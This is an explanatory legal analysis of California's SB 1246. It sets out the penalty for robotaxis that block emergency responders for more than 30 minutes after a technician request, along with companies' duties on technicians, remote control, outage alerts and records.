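# California's penalty for robotaxis that block first responders (Senate Bill 1246, 2026)

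## How California regulates robotaxis, and what it changed in autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246), a California law on what companies must do when their driverless vehicles get in the way of emergency services. On 2 October, International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported fines of up to $10,000 for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. The next day, Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, wrote about a "new rule" for robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver inside.

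Senate Bill 1246, by State Senator Dave Cortese, is a statute (Chapter 1021 of the Statutes of 2026), so no agency can repeal it. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a notice from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, lists the main duties. A company must send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, make it possible to move or shut down a vehicle remotely, tell cities and counties when an outage affects its fleet, and report response times to the state every quarter. If a vehicle blocks ambulances, fire engines or police for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician, a city attorney or county counsel can sue the company for a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle. These provisions apply from 1 July 2028, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Until then,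 a 2024 act, Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), and regulations that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued in April 2026 govern how the companies deal with firefighters and police.

### How a stuck robotaxi gets help

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a driverless car. When it occasionally cannot handle a situation, it falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a controlled stop. This does little harm beside a quiet kerb, but in a traffic lane the car is an obstacle until somebody gets it moving. The DMV calls it an immobilization when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

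A remote assistant may be able to help before it comes to that. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the DMV's definitions. A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who gives the vehicle information or advice, or sets it a new goal, and leaves the driving to the software. A remote driver is also elsewhere but does some or all of the driving in real time, controlling the steering, brakes and accelerator.

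If neither can free the car, a person, called a "local incident technician" in SB 1246, has to travel to it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), under the early summer version of the bill the technician responds on site for the company, may deal with emergency officials on the vehicle's behalf and may move the vehicle. The service includes towing.

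Remote help needs a working data connection and somebody free to answer. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs most of California's robotaxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's June analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Each assistant probably covered fewer cars than that, since some of the fleet would have been off the road at any moment, though it is unclear how many. This staffing works as long as few cars need advice at once. A technician sent to the car doesn't need a data connection but must get through the same traffic as everyone else.

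A robotaxi's design also affects how easily it can be moved. Waymo's vehicles already have a manual override that lets people at the scene disable the car, put it in neutral and push it aside. Amazon's Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel, so a fire crew at the scene depends much more on the company's remote staff.

Public data has long covered collisions far better than stalled cars. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. They reported 927 in the twelve months before June 2026, and since 2021 their reports have included 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths. The DMV had no comparable data on stalled cars. Before the 2026 regulations, it learned of them only through social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation.

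### From a testing law to two permits

California first legislated on autonomous vehicles in 2012, when Senate Bill 1298 let companies test them on public roads with a driver. The state defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive itself at level 3, 4 or 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, though level 3 still requires a human operator to be present. The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and finalized rules for testing and deploying vehicles without a driver in April 2018.

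Much of the 2018 scheme remains in force. It placed the legal duties on the manufacturer, defined as the company that equips a vehicle to drive itself. The manufacturer had to tell the DMV the vehicle's "operational design domain", the places, road types and weather in which it can run. It also had to give police a plan for dealing with its vehicles, tell local authorities in writing where and when it would test, and maintain a communication link through which a remote operator could follow the vehicle's location and status and talk to the passengers. Firefighters and police outside the car had no guaranteed way to talk to the operator until AB 1777 added one. To charge fares, a company needed a deployment permit, which required it to certify that its vehicles could comply with all the rules of the road. If it then failed to comply with the regulations, the DMV's only sanctions were to suspend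 or revoke the permit.

The DMV now issues three permits: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Since April 2026, a company with cars of ordinary weight must log 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can get a permit for driverless testing or deployment. The DMV must approve a deployment application once it finds that the company has done the testing needed to show its vehicles are safe on public roads and has met the regulations.

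The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately regulates carrying the public for money. A robotaxi company first needs a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine and charter-bus companies hold. Tesla was seeking one in early 2025, but the permit alone would not allow it to run autonomous rides (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A robotaxi company must then join one of the commission's autonomous vehicle programmes, each of which requires a matching DMV permit. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* dates the pilot programmes to May 2018 and the deployment programmes to November 2020.

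| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC programme | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Testing permit (with a driver) | Drivered pilot | No |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing permit | Driverless pilot | No |
| Commercial service | Deployment permit | Drivered or driverless deployment | Yes |

The CPUC also requires a passenger safety plan for driverless service, whether pilot or deployment. Companies in the deployment programmes report to it every quarter on matters such as miles travelled, pick-up and drop-off areas and wheelchair-accessible rides.

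No step in this process requires a city's consent. A city can object, as San Francisco did in January 2023, when its transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial service throughout the city. The authority cited 911 calls about vehicles that had blocked traffic, some for minutes and some for hours. That August, the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge fares there. In 2024, Cortese tried to change this process with Senate Bill 915, which would have required robotaxi services to get local authorization to operate within a city's limits. The bill never left the Assembly Transportation Committee.

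Even before SB 1246, charter-party law allowed a city attorney to bring actions over violations connected with "a transaction involving the transportation of passengers", according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. It is not clear that an empty car blocking a fire engine counts as such a transaction. SB 1246 leaves permits with the state but lets cities' lawyers bring their own claim after an incident.

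### Who operates in California in late 2026

In June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Transportation counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six with a permit to test without one. It reported that three companies had received a permit to deploy vehicles without a human driver and one had received a permit to deploy a level 3 vehicle, but that only "one or two" companies currently held any deployment permit. Part of the difference is Cruise, which lost its permits after a crash in October 2023 and never returned to driverless service. The California DMV (2025) listed Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo as the companies with permission to deploy. Mercedes-Benz could deploy on freeways and highways in the daytime, at up to 40 miles an hour, and Nuro could deploy in two counties south of San Francisco. Of the three, only Waymo appears in CPUC's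 *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, the commission's table of passenger permits.

The July analysis likewise found a single company in commercial deployment under the CPUC. That count still appears to be right at the end of November 2026. Zoox is the company most likely to change it. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reported on 30 July that a federal exemption allows Zoox to charge for rides in its purpose-built vehicle, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year. Zoox still needed California's two deployment permits. In September it was carrying passengers in San Francisco for free, judging by the title of TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reported that Zoox began driving there on 25 November, with employees as its first riders and a public waitlist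 to follow. The CPUC's undated table lists Zoox only in the two pilot programmes, where fares are forbidden. The table could lag behind a recent decision, but the free rides and staff-only rides suggest that Zoox is still in the pilots. Tesla does not appear in the table, and in March 2025 its DMV permit covered only testing with a driver.

Waymo's service grew quickly in the year the Legislature debated SB 1246. In August the CPUC cleared it to expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. At the start of September it opened to the public in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities nationwide by the count in Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Sacramento did not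 open with them, although CBS News' *Sacramento Waymo rollout expected next month as city prepares for driverless vehicles* (2026) had pointed to an August start there. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of added coverage across Los Angeles, San Diego, the Bay Area and two cities outside California, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

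Waymo says little about how many cars it runs in each place. The best figures are Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026) reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* at the start of September. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco region, covering more than 860 square kilometres (about 330 square miles), and more than 900 in Los Angeles, covering more than 310 square kilometres (about 120 square miles). On these estimates, the two areas together have roughly half of Waymo's US cars.

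Ridership is better documented because Waymo has to report it. Using CPUC data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and its highest monthly total so far. A year earlier, the monthly total was a little over a million. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, and these empty cars can also block a fire crew's way.

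Testing adds less traffic than commercial service does. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The cars had no driver inside for nearly half of those miles. Waymo's commercial service drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

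Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles nationwide in October 2026, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, up from the figure of 3,000 that legislators had in June. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, six months before SB 1246 starts to apply, and will pay for some of them out of $5 billion in debt that it raised in October.

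## The 30-minute penalty: when it applies, who can sue and what a court can order

Section 38806 of the Vehicle Code sets both of SB 1246's penalties. One is up to $10,000 per vehicle for blocking emergency crews or police. The other is up to $5,000 for each breach of section 38801, which covers sending technicians and warning cities about outages. A judge decides whether anyone pays and how much. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the section as the Governor signed it, but the site's summary still describes an older draft.

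### What a city has to prove

For the $10,000 penalty, a city has to establish four facts, normally by showing that each is more likely than not:

- An autonomous vehicle was operating as a commercial vehicle.
- It caused an obstruction during an emergency event, an emergency operation or a law enforcement operation, or interfered with one in some other way.
- An emergency response official asked for a local incident technician.
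- The obstruction or interference went on for more than 30 minutes from that request.

The city does not have to show that the company was careless. A car can meet these conditions whether it stopped because of a freak software fault or one its maker knew about and ignored. Carelessness matters only when the judge decides whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be.

The act defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A house fire or a cardiac arrest qualifies. But the penalty covers "emergency events, emergency operations, or law enforcement operations", and the act defines none of those phrases. Read literally, "law enforcement operations" includes police work that involves no emergency, such as serving a warrant or working a crime scene hours after the danger has passed.

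The word "during" is harder to interpret. The penalty applies to a vehicle that "causes an obstruction during" an emergency event or that "otherwise causes interference with" one. A power cut across half a city is sudden and threatens essential services, so it probably counts as an emergency event in its own right. A robotaxi that blocks an ordinary junction during the power cut has therefore caused an obstruction during the event, even if no fire engine came down the street. A city attorney could argue that this is enough, and could cite the Legislature's findings, which describe stalled vehicles as a threat to traffic and mobility as well as to emergency response. The company would answer that "otherwise" makes obstruction one kind of interference, so the vehicle must have interfered with somebody's emergency work. A judge would probably hesitate to order $10,000 for a traffic jam that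 no responder encountered, but the literal wording favours the city.

The same word can also help the company. Say a fire crew asks for a technician, finds another route and puts the fire out 20 minutes after the request. The car may still be in the road at minute 40, but it obstructed the street during the emergency for only 20 minutes. Many emergency calls are short, so on this reading the penalty would mostly apply to long incidents such as large fires and police standoffs.

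### When the 30 minutes begin

Under the statute, the 30-minute period runs "from the moment an emergency response official requests a local incident technician". Minutes before the request do not count, and if nobody requests a technician, the period never begins. Early press summaries by Moon and International Business Times UK gave the limit simply as 30 minutes of obstruction.

An emergency response official can make the request. The term covers dispatchers, police officers and first responders and, for this chapter of the code, public employees who direct traffic or enforce traffic and parking rules. For example, a parking officer who finds a robotaxi in front of an ambulance can make the request.

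Under Section 38801, an official would usually ask the company's remote staff for help first. If the official decides that the remote staff cannot reasonably deal with the problem, the official can request a technician through the company's emergency telephone line or the car's two-way voice device. The 30 minutes would therefore not include any time a remote assistant had already spent trying to move the car out of the way.

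Officials may not have to wait that long, because another clause of section 38801 requires the company to send a technician whenever an official or a 911 centre requests one, even if nobody has tried remote help first. The penalty paragraph likewise refers only to a request. A fire department could tell its dispatchers to ask for a technician on the first call, and it would lose nothing if the remote assistant then freed the car. The company could object that the official never made the required judgement about remote help. That objection seems weak given the broader clause, but no court has ruled on it.

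The time of a request is easy to establish if someone at the company answers the phone, but less clear if nobody does. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) relays an account from the bill's author and sponsor that San Francisco officials spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo during the December 2025 power cut. An official on hold has not yet asked for anything, so a company could argue that the 30 minutes start only when it answers. A judge would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would reward companies for understaffing their phone lines. Companies must already answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but section 38806 attaches no penalty to a slow answer.

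The clock stops when the obstruction or interference ends. A company misses the limit if its technician arrives after 25 minutes and needs another ten to move the car. If a remote assistant gets the car out of the way in minute 29, the company has met the limit, even if the technician hasn't arrived. In practice the paragraph sets a deadline for clearing the road, and the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance described it that way in July.

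A company can avoid the penalty if firefighters move its car within 30 minutes, even though moving it is the company's job. Waymo's manual override lets a crew push the car aside, and the obstruction ends once the road is clear. The city could still argue that the car interfered with the operation by taking firefighters away from the fire, but it would have to show that this interference also lasted more than 30 minutes.

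### The smaller penalty for failing to send a technician

Under section 38801, a company must dispatch a technician immediately when it learns that one of its vehicles is stuck and obstructing traffic, and when an official asks. It must also alert local authorities to a fleetwide failure that could create a traffic hazard or delay emergency crews. Each violation is subject to a penalty of up to $5,000, even if no ambulance was delayed and 30 minutes have not passed.

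SFCTA's statement that "other violations" carry fines of up to $5,000 is too broad. The same chapter of the code also requires companies to keep records and sets duties on moving cars that have no steering wheel, but section 38806 sets no amount for breaking either rule. The official digest in CalMatters is more precise because it describes the lawsuits as covering only "specified violations".

Arriving late is not a listed violation either. In his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senator Dave Cortese promised that when something goes wrong "a human being is there to respond, immediately". In the statute, "immediately" describes when the technician must set out. The DMV must adopt guidelines on reasonable arrival times by 1 July 2028, but section 38806 attaches no penalty to missing them. A company that immediately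 dispatches someone from a depot an hour away has arguably complied with section 38801. Its financial reason to keep technicians close by is the $10,000 penalty, because a technician an hour away can't clear a road in 30 minutes.

### A blocked fire station, minute by minute

Suppose a robotaxi with a paying passenger stops across the doors of a fire station at 14:00 one day in the autumn of 2028, as the crew is leaving for a large fire that will burn all afternoon. The company detects the stop and immediately sends a technician. A remote assistant tries to move the car and fails, so at 14:10 the captain asks for a technician. The technician moves the car away from the doors at 14:38.

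The car has held up the crew for 38 minutes, but only 28 of them count toward the 30 minutes, so a court cannot impose the $10,000 penalty. It cannot impose the $5,000 penalty either, because the company dispatched its technician immediately.

If the technician takes until 14:45 to clear the robotaxi, 35 minutes count and the city can sue for up to $10,000. Clearing it at exactly 14:40 would still be in time, because the penalty requires an obstruction of more than 30 minutes.

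Now suppose the company sends nobody until 14:25. If the technician clears the doors by 14:38, the larger penalty doesn't apply, but the company has broken its duty to dispatch immediately and faces a penalty of up to $5,000. If the late start delays clearing the doors until 14:45, both penalties can apply. Section 38806 doesn't make the city choose between them, so the maximum is $15,000. A city attorney might also count two breaches of section 38801, one for the alert that the company ignored at 14:00 and one for the request that it ignored at 14:10. The company would reply that it committed only one breach by failing to send a technician.

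| What happens | Minutes blocked | Minutes that count | Most a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician leaves at once and clears the doors at 14:38 | 38 | 28 | Nothing |
| Technician leaves at once and clears the doors at 14:45 | 45 | 35 | $10,000 |
| Technician leaves at 14:25 and clears the doors at 14:38 | 38 | 28 | $5,000 |
| Technician leaves at 14:25 and clears the doors at 14:45 | 45 | 35 | $15,000 |
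| Technician leaves at once but arrives only at 15:30; no official asks for one | 90 | 0 | Nothing |

The table assumes that a late dispatch is a single violation. The last row is the most awkward for a fire department, because the captain might spend the whole time on the phone with the remote assistant and never ask for a technician. The car would then block the station for an hour and a half, and the company would owe no penalty.

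If an outage stops 40 robotaxis at once, and each is still blocking an emergency operation 35 minutes after a request, the $10,000 penalties could total up to $400,000. Failures to send technicians or to alert the city would be separate violations, at up to $5,000 each. Many of the 40 cars would probably be blocking only ordinary traffic, though, and those cars would count towards the total only if a court accepted that the outage was itself an emergency event. Even the full $400,000 is less than 0.01% of the $5 billion in debt that Waymo raised in October 2026.

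### Who can sue

Only a city attorney or a county counsel, the lawyers for local governments, can bring the case. They would sue on behalf of a city, a county or, in San Francisco, the combined city and county. Any penalty goes to the government that sued.

Section 38806 leaves out several parties that might want to sue. It gives no role to the Attorney General or district attorneys, although charter-party law lets them go to court, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. Independent fire districts, which protect many parts of California, would also have to persuade a city or county to act for them. The section also gives no claim to an ambulance company or to a patient who waited for the ambulance.

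A city can sue over violations within its limits, and a county over those in its unincorporated areas (land outside any city). The drafting is a little loose, because one sentence lets a "jurisdiction" sue over violations within the limits of the city or county, and a county's limits include its cities. But the next sentence mentions only unincorporated areas, and it would be pointless if counties could already sue over violations inside cities. So Los Angeles County probably cannot sue over a blocked street in the City of Los Angeles.

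A police officer at the scene cannot write a ticket for this penalty. In April, Cortese and the bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, told Senate Judiciary Committee staff that they intended local governments to enforce the penalties much like other traffic violations. The committee replied that civil penalties generally go through the courts and that a judge would probably not read the bill as allowing anything else, and it suggested that Cortese clarify the point. The enacted section does so by naming the lawyers who can sue and leaving the penalty to the court.

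An officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which is not a fine. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* lists its minimum contents: the alleged traffic violation, its date, time and location, and the car's licence plate number. The notice could later help a city attorney support the fire crew's account of where the car was. For the $10,000 penalty, the city would also need to know when the request was made and when the road cleared. Dispatch logs should usually supply both times, and the city could check them against the response times that companies must record under the act.

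Section 38806 also provides that a violation is not a crime. By contrast, a passenger carrier that breaks charter-party law or disobeys the CPUC commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in a county jail, or both. The new penalty can be larger than that fine.

Section 38806 does not limit or expand local governments' other enforcement powers. A city that can already tow an illegally stopped car or ticket its owner can still do so, and can also sue under the section.

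The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance thought that letting local government lawyers sue was "significant and maybe unprecedented" for vehicles that carry only goods, which therefore need only DMV permits. It saw a precedent for passenger services in the charter-party law. The committee was analysing a June draft that would also have let cities sue over breaches of a company's permit, which the enacted section does not allow.

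Companies and industry groups that opposed the bill warned in April of a patchwork of local enforcement in a field that the DMV and CPUC regulate statewide. The concern has some merit because, although the 30-minute limit and the $10,000 ceiling are the same everywhere, each city decides whether to sue, and judges in different counties may value similar delays differently. Cost may matter more than local politics. Even if both penalties apply, a lawsuit over one car will rarely bring in more than $15,000. The section does not provide for the company to pay the city's legal fees, so a contested case could easily cost more than it brings in. City attorneys will probably save the penalty for serious delays, large outages or a run of incidents they can combine in one case.

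### What the judge must weigh

Both penalties have a maximum and no minimum. Even after a city has proved its case, the judge can order a token amount or nothing at all. In deciding, the judge has to consider the following:

- the nature, severity, duration and consequences of the violation
- any interference with emergency response, traffic or public safety
- whether the violation was isolated or repeated
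- any other relevant circumstance, for or against the company

The blocked fire station shows how these could work. Once the obstruction has passed the 30-minute mark, a court may also consider the ten minutes before the captain's request, since they are arguably part of its duration and certainly part of its consequences. A delay that let a fire spread to a second house would weigh more heavily than one in which a neighbouring station covered the call. For a large operator, repetition may matter most, because a company with thousands of cars will have other incidents and a city attorney will probably list them.

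The judge may also consider circumstances "beyond the manufacturer's reasonable control" that materially contributed to the violation. The judge does not have to give them any weight, and they do not cancel the violation. A mobile network outage would likely qualify, as would a street that the fire department had closed to the technician. A shortage of technicians normally would not, because the company decides how many to employ.

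A power cut is less straightforward. Robotaxi companies don't control the electricity grid, but they decide how their software behaves at a dark traffic light and how many remote staff are on duty when hundreds of cars send requests for advice at once. A company could blame the grid, and the city could respond that the problem was how the company handled the outage. The company's argument would be much harder to make after a second outage of the same kind, because it would have known what to expect.

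### Points a court would have to settle

**Does one request cover many cars?** The penalty is "per autonomous vehicle", but the clock starts when an official requests "a" technician, and section 38801 refers to sending one to "an" autonomous vehicle. In the outage with 40 stalled cars, a company could argue that one phone call started the clock for only one car. It would then face a penalty of $10,000 instead of $400,000. A city would answer that its dispatcher asked for help with the whole outage and that nobody should have to make the same request 40 times during an emergency. The city's reading fits better with a law that has separate provisions for fleetwide failures. Still, a dispatcher could avoid the argument by asking for a technician at every known location and noting the time.

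**Who is the defendant?** The defendant for the $5,000 penalty is the "autonomous vehicle manufacturer", because section 38801 puts its duties on that party. The $10,000 paragraph describes a vehicle that causes an obstruction but doesn't say who has to pay. The rest of section 38806 suggests the manufacturer, since the judge may consider what was within the manufacturer's reasonable control. In July the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance noted that the Vehicle Code defines "autonomous vehicle" and "manufacturer" separately but does not clearly define the full term, and the enacted chapter doesn't define it either. The code's existing definition of a manufacturer also covers a company that installs self-driving technology in someone else's vehicle.

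This hardly matters for Waymo and Zoox, since each supplies the technology and runs the service. It could matter if a ride-hailing company bought driverless cars from a manufacturer and ran them itself. The ride-hailing company might employ the technicians and choose the streets, yet the manufacturer would be the more likely defendant. A cautious city attorney would sue both. The two companies would probably have agreed in their contract which of them pays.

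**Do unpaid rides count?** The $10,000 penalty applies only to an autonomous vehicle "operating as a commercial vehicle", another term the chapter does not define. A court would very likely use the Vehicle Code's general definition in section 260, because SB 1246 itself refers to that section in its provisions on police training. Section 260, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers vehicles "used or maintained" to carry people for hire, compensation or profit, and vehicles meant primarily for carrying property. It expressly excludes passenger vehicles that do not carry people for hire, compensation or profit.

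A Waymo car carrying a paying passenger is plainly a commercial vehicle. An empty one on its way to the next fare should be one too, since the company still maintains it for paid transport. A company might object that an empty car is not "operating as" a commercial vehicle, but nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, and exempting them would leave much of the problem unaddressed. Driverless delivery vans and trucks count because of what they carry, whether or not anyone has paid for that trip.

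Free rides, such as those Zoox was giving in San Francisco in September 2026, are the hardest case. Zoox could say that the exclusion covers its cars because nobody hires or pays for them, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee described the CPUC pilot as a "non-commercial service for testing purposes". A city would stress the word "profit". A company that gives free rides to win future customers is still seeking profit, and section 260 does not require each trip to make money. The June draft would have settled the matter for the city, because it covered any driverless vehicle used "as part of a commercial enterprise", but that wording was later removed, which helps Zoox.

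Number plates might provide some evidence. California DMV's *Vehicle Industry Registration Procedures Manual* requires commercial plates on passenger-type vehicles that carry people for hire, such as taxis, rental limousines and ambulances. But another section of the manual lets owners register these vehicles as either passenger or commercial, so plates alone would not decide a case. On balance, the exclusion in section 260 seems to favour a company that charges nothing, at least while state rules forbid it to charge.

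Such a company would still face the $5,000 penalty. The duty to send a technician immediately after a crash or breakdown, or at an official's request, applies to autonomous vehicles generally, commercial or not. If an unpaid test car blocked the fire station and its maker sent nobody, the city could sue over the failure to send a technician even if it could not sue over the blocked doors.

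## The duties behind the penalty: technicians, remote control, outage notices and records

Most of SB 1246 sets out what a company must do before a fire crew has waited 30 minutes. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the bill rewrites section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which AB 1777 created for emergency telephone lines and geofencing messages (instructions to keep vehicles out of an area). It also adds section 38754, on remote drivers, and a new chapter on technicians, vehicles without manual controls, training and records.

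### Remote staff and their connection to the car

A company must have enough communications capacity, reserved or otherwise assured by contract with a network provider, for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at once. The company sets that number through its own hazard analysis and capacity planning, so one that underestimates it could technically comply unless the DMV challenges the analysis.

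The staffing rule is stricter. Remote drivers or assistants must be able to respond immediately to "all calls or incidents" that need their support, however many arrive together. The act sets no ratio of staff to cars. With the staffing described to legislators in June, Waymo could probably comply on an ordinary day, but not if several hundred cars needed help within minutes of each other. The only exception is for a car that loses its mobile connection because of a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's direct control, so a power cut counts only if it also takes down the mobile network.

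Companies must also acknowledge an emergency geofencing message within two minutes. AB 1777 already gives them two minutes to pass the instruction to their fleets but doesn't require a reply, so the official who sent the message may not know whether anyone has read it.

Section 38754 requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence that is valid for driving in California and of the right class for the vehicle. The DMV's April 2026 rules also require a valid licence, but the department told the California Assembly Committee on Transportation that a foreign one counts, which allows companies to run remote operations from abroad. SB 1246 stops companies from using remote drivers based abroad. A foreign licence might still suffice for a remote driver working in the United States, although SFCTA and the Office of Senator Dave Cortese both describe the rule as requiring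 a US licence.

Remote assistants, who advise the software without driving, can still work overseas. The Legislature declared in its findings that people "providing remote input" must also be in the United States, because distance can delay communication with the car. But findings explain a law's purpose and don't create duties. According to Senator Dave Cortese's office, an earlier version of the bill would have applied the location rule to assistants and technicians too. The enacted rule may change little for Waymo, the state's largest operator, because the company relies on remote assistants.

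### Sending a technician

Existing law does not require companies to help at the scene when their cars crash or block a road, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), written for the League of California Cities. From July 2028, section 38801 will require a company to dispatch a technician immediately, even if no official asks, when it learns of a crash or other incident that leaves a car immobilized, obstructs traffic or emergency access, creates a road hazard or requires help on site. An electronic alert from the car is enough to trigger this duty.

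Read literally, this covers many minor stops. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but people moved just over 60 stalled vehicles, according to Conklin. Sending a technician to every car that was about to drive off by itself would make little sense.

The DMV defines immobilization more narrowly, requiring that somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a vehicle with no manual controls also counts as immobilized if it needs help from a remote driver. Under this definition, a car that starts moving again after advice from a remote assistant was not immobilized. SB 1246 doesn't adopt the DMV's definition, and its own rule also covers a car that only obstructs traffic. A cautious company would send the technician as soon as a car reports that it is blocking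 a lane, and call the technician back if remote staff free it first.

The technician must deal with officials on the company's behalf and have "the authority and ability" to move or tow the car.

The act also restricts who may employ technicians. They can work for:

- the manufacturer itself
- a contractor that employs at least 50 local incident technicians
- a contractor that uses a tow truck operator, provided that the towing firm also has an arrangement with the Highway Patrol, local police, or a state or local transportation agency

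The 50-technician threshold was already in the June draft, and the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called it "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure. It reasoned that a small local towing company might clear the street sooner if the nearest qualifying technician were half an hour away. The committee also thought that the rule could create jobs and that technicians who knew the vehicles and the company would be better at working with officials. The towing option in the enacted version partly addresses the committee's objection by letting small firms that already tow for the police take part.

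That option is clumsily worded. The act says technicians must be employees of the manufacturer or its contractor, but a tow truck driver would normally work for the towing firm that the contractor hired. It is also unclear whether a manufacturer can hire a small towing firm directly. A court would probably allow both arrangements, since the option would otherwise have little use.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

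For commercial vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's, section 38803 requires that remote staff be able to do the following:

- put the vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it
- make it move as an official directs
- switch it off and keep it stationary until an official directs otherwise

The statute joins the three abilities with "or", so a company could argue that one is enough. But a vehicle that remote staff can only switch off would still block a fire engine, so the DMV would have good reason to require all three.

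Remote control doesn't work if the vehicle has lost its data connection. When remote staff can't move the vehicle out of the way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, whichever the official requests. Unlike the staffing rule, this duty has no exception for a telecommunications failure.

The DMV must not permit the deployment of a vehicle that fails to comply with section 38803. This affects Zoox, which needs a deployment permit before it can charge fares. Zoox will probably have to comply from July 2028 even if it gets its permit earlier, because the ban covers "the deployment of any autonomous vehicle", not only new permits. The ban doesn't mention testing permits.

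### When many cars fail at once

In a fleetwide failure, the company must immediately alert the affected cities and counties, including their emergency dispatchers, and give the location and status of the affected cars. It must also send technicians "where appropriate" to cars that remote staff can't recover. This is more realistic than sending somebody to every stopped car, and a company would probably argue that this duty replaces the general dispatch duty during an outage. Officials still have the right to request a technician for a particular car.

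A failure is fleetwide if it comes from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system, and stops or endangers "a substantial number" of one company's cars within a local jurisdiction. The June draft covered any event that could affect multiple vehicles on the same system, wherever they were. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that this could overwhelm dispatchers with notices of minor incidents. The enacted definition addresses much of that concern, but nobody has said how many cars count as substantial. Ten stalled cars are less than 1% of Waymo's estimated fleet in the San Francisco region but could be every robotaxi in a small suburb.

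A company might also argue that a power cut arises from the electricity grid and not from any system its cars share. The city has the better argument if the cars stopped because their shared software couldn't handle dark traffic lights. The act doesn't specify whether the company must update its first notice as cars move or more of them stall.

### Police training and company records

The Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training, which sets training standards for California's police, must create a voluntary course on commercial driverless vehicles. The course will teach officers to use manual override systems, deal with a driverless vehicle in an emergency and issue notices of noncompliance. It is not for dispatchers or parking officers, although either can start the 30-minute period by requesting a technician.

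Companies whose vehicles have an override must already train police and firefighters to use it. Under SB 1246, the commission will set uniform standards for that training, certify each company's materials and charge the companies for the work. These provisions also start on 1 July 2028, but the act doesn't say when the first course or certificate must be ready, so officers may have to use the new law for some time before they can take the course.

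Each company must keep records of its technicians' response times and of how it handled fleetwide failures, emergencies, immobilized vehicles, obstructions, crashes and officials' requests. It must send these records to the DMV every quarter. The DMV may share them with the CPUC and must publish quarterly summary statistics for each company.

The DMV's April 2026 rules already require reports on immobilizations, including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. SB 1246 adds the technicians' response times, which should help show how often companies come close to the 30-minute limit. But summary statistics don't show what happened in a particular incident, and the act gives cities no automatic access to the underlying records.

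### How fast is fast enough?

In writing its guidelines on how soon a technician should arrive after a request, due by 1 July 2028, the DMV must consider:

- whether the area is urban, suburban, rural or remote
- the type and severity of the incident
- road and traffic conditions, including whether the car is on a freeway or an evacuation route
- the size and concentration of the company's local fleet, and whether it has enough technicians for several incidents at once
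- other operational or safety factors, including what first responders need

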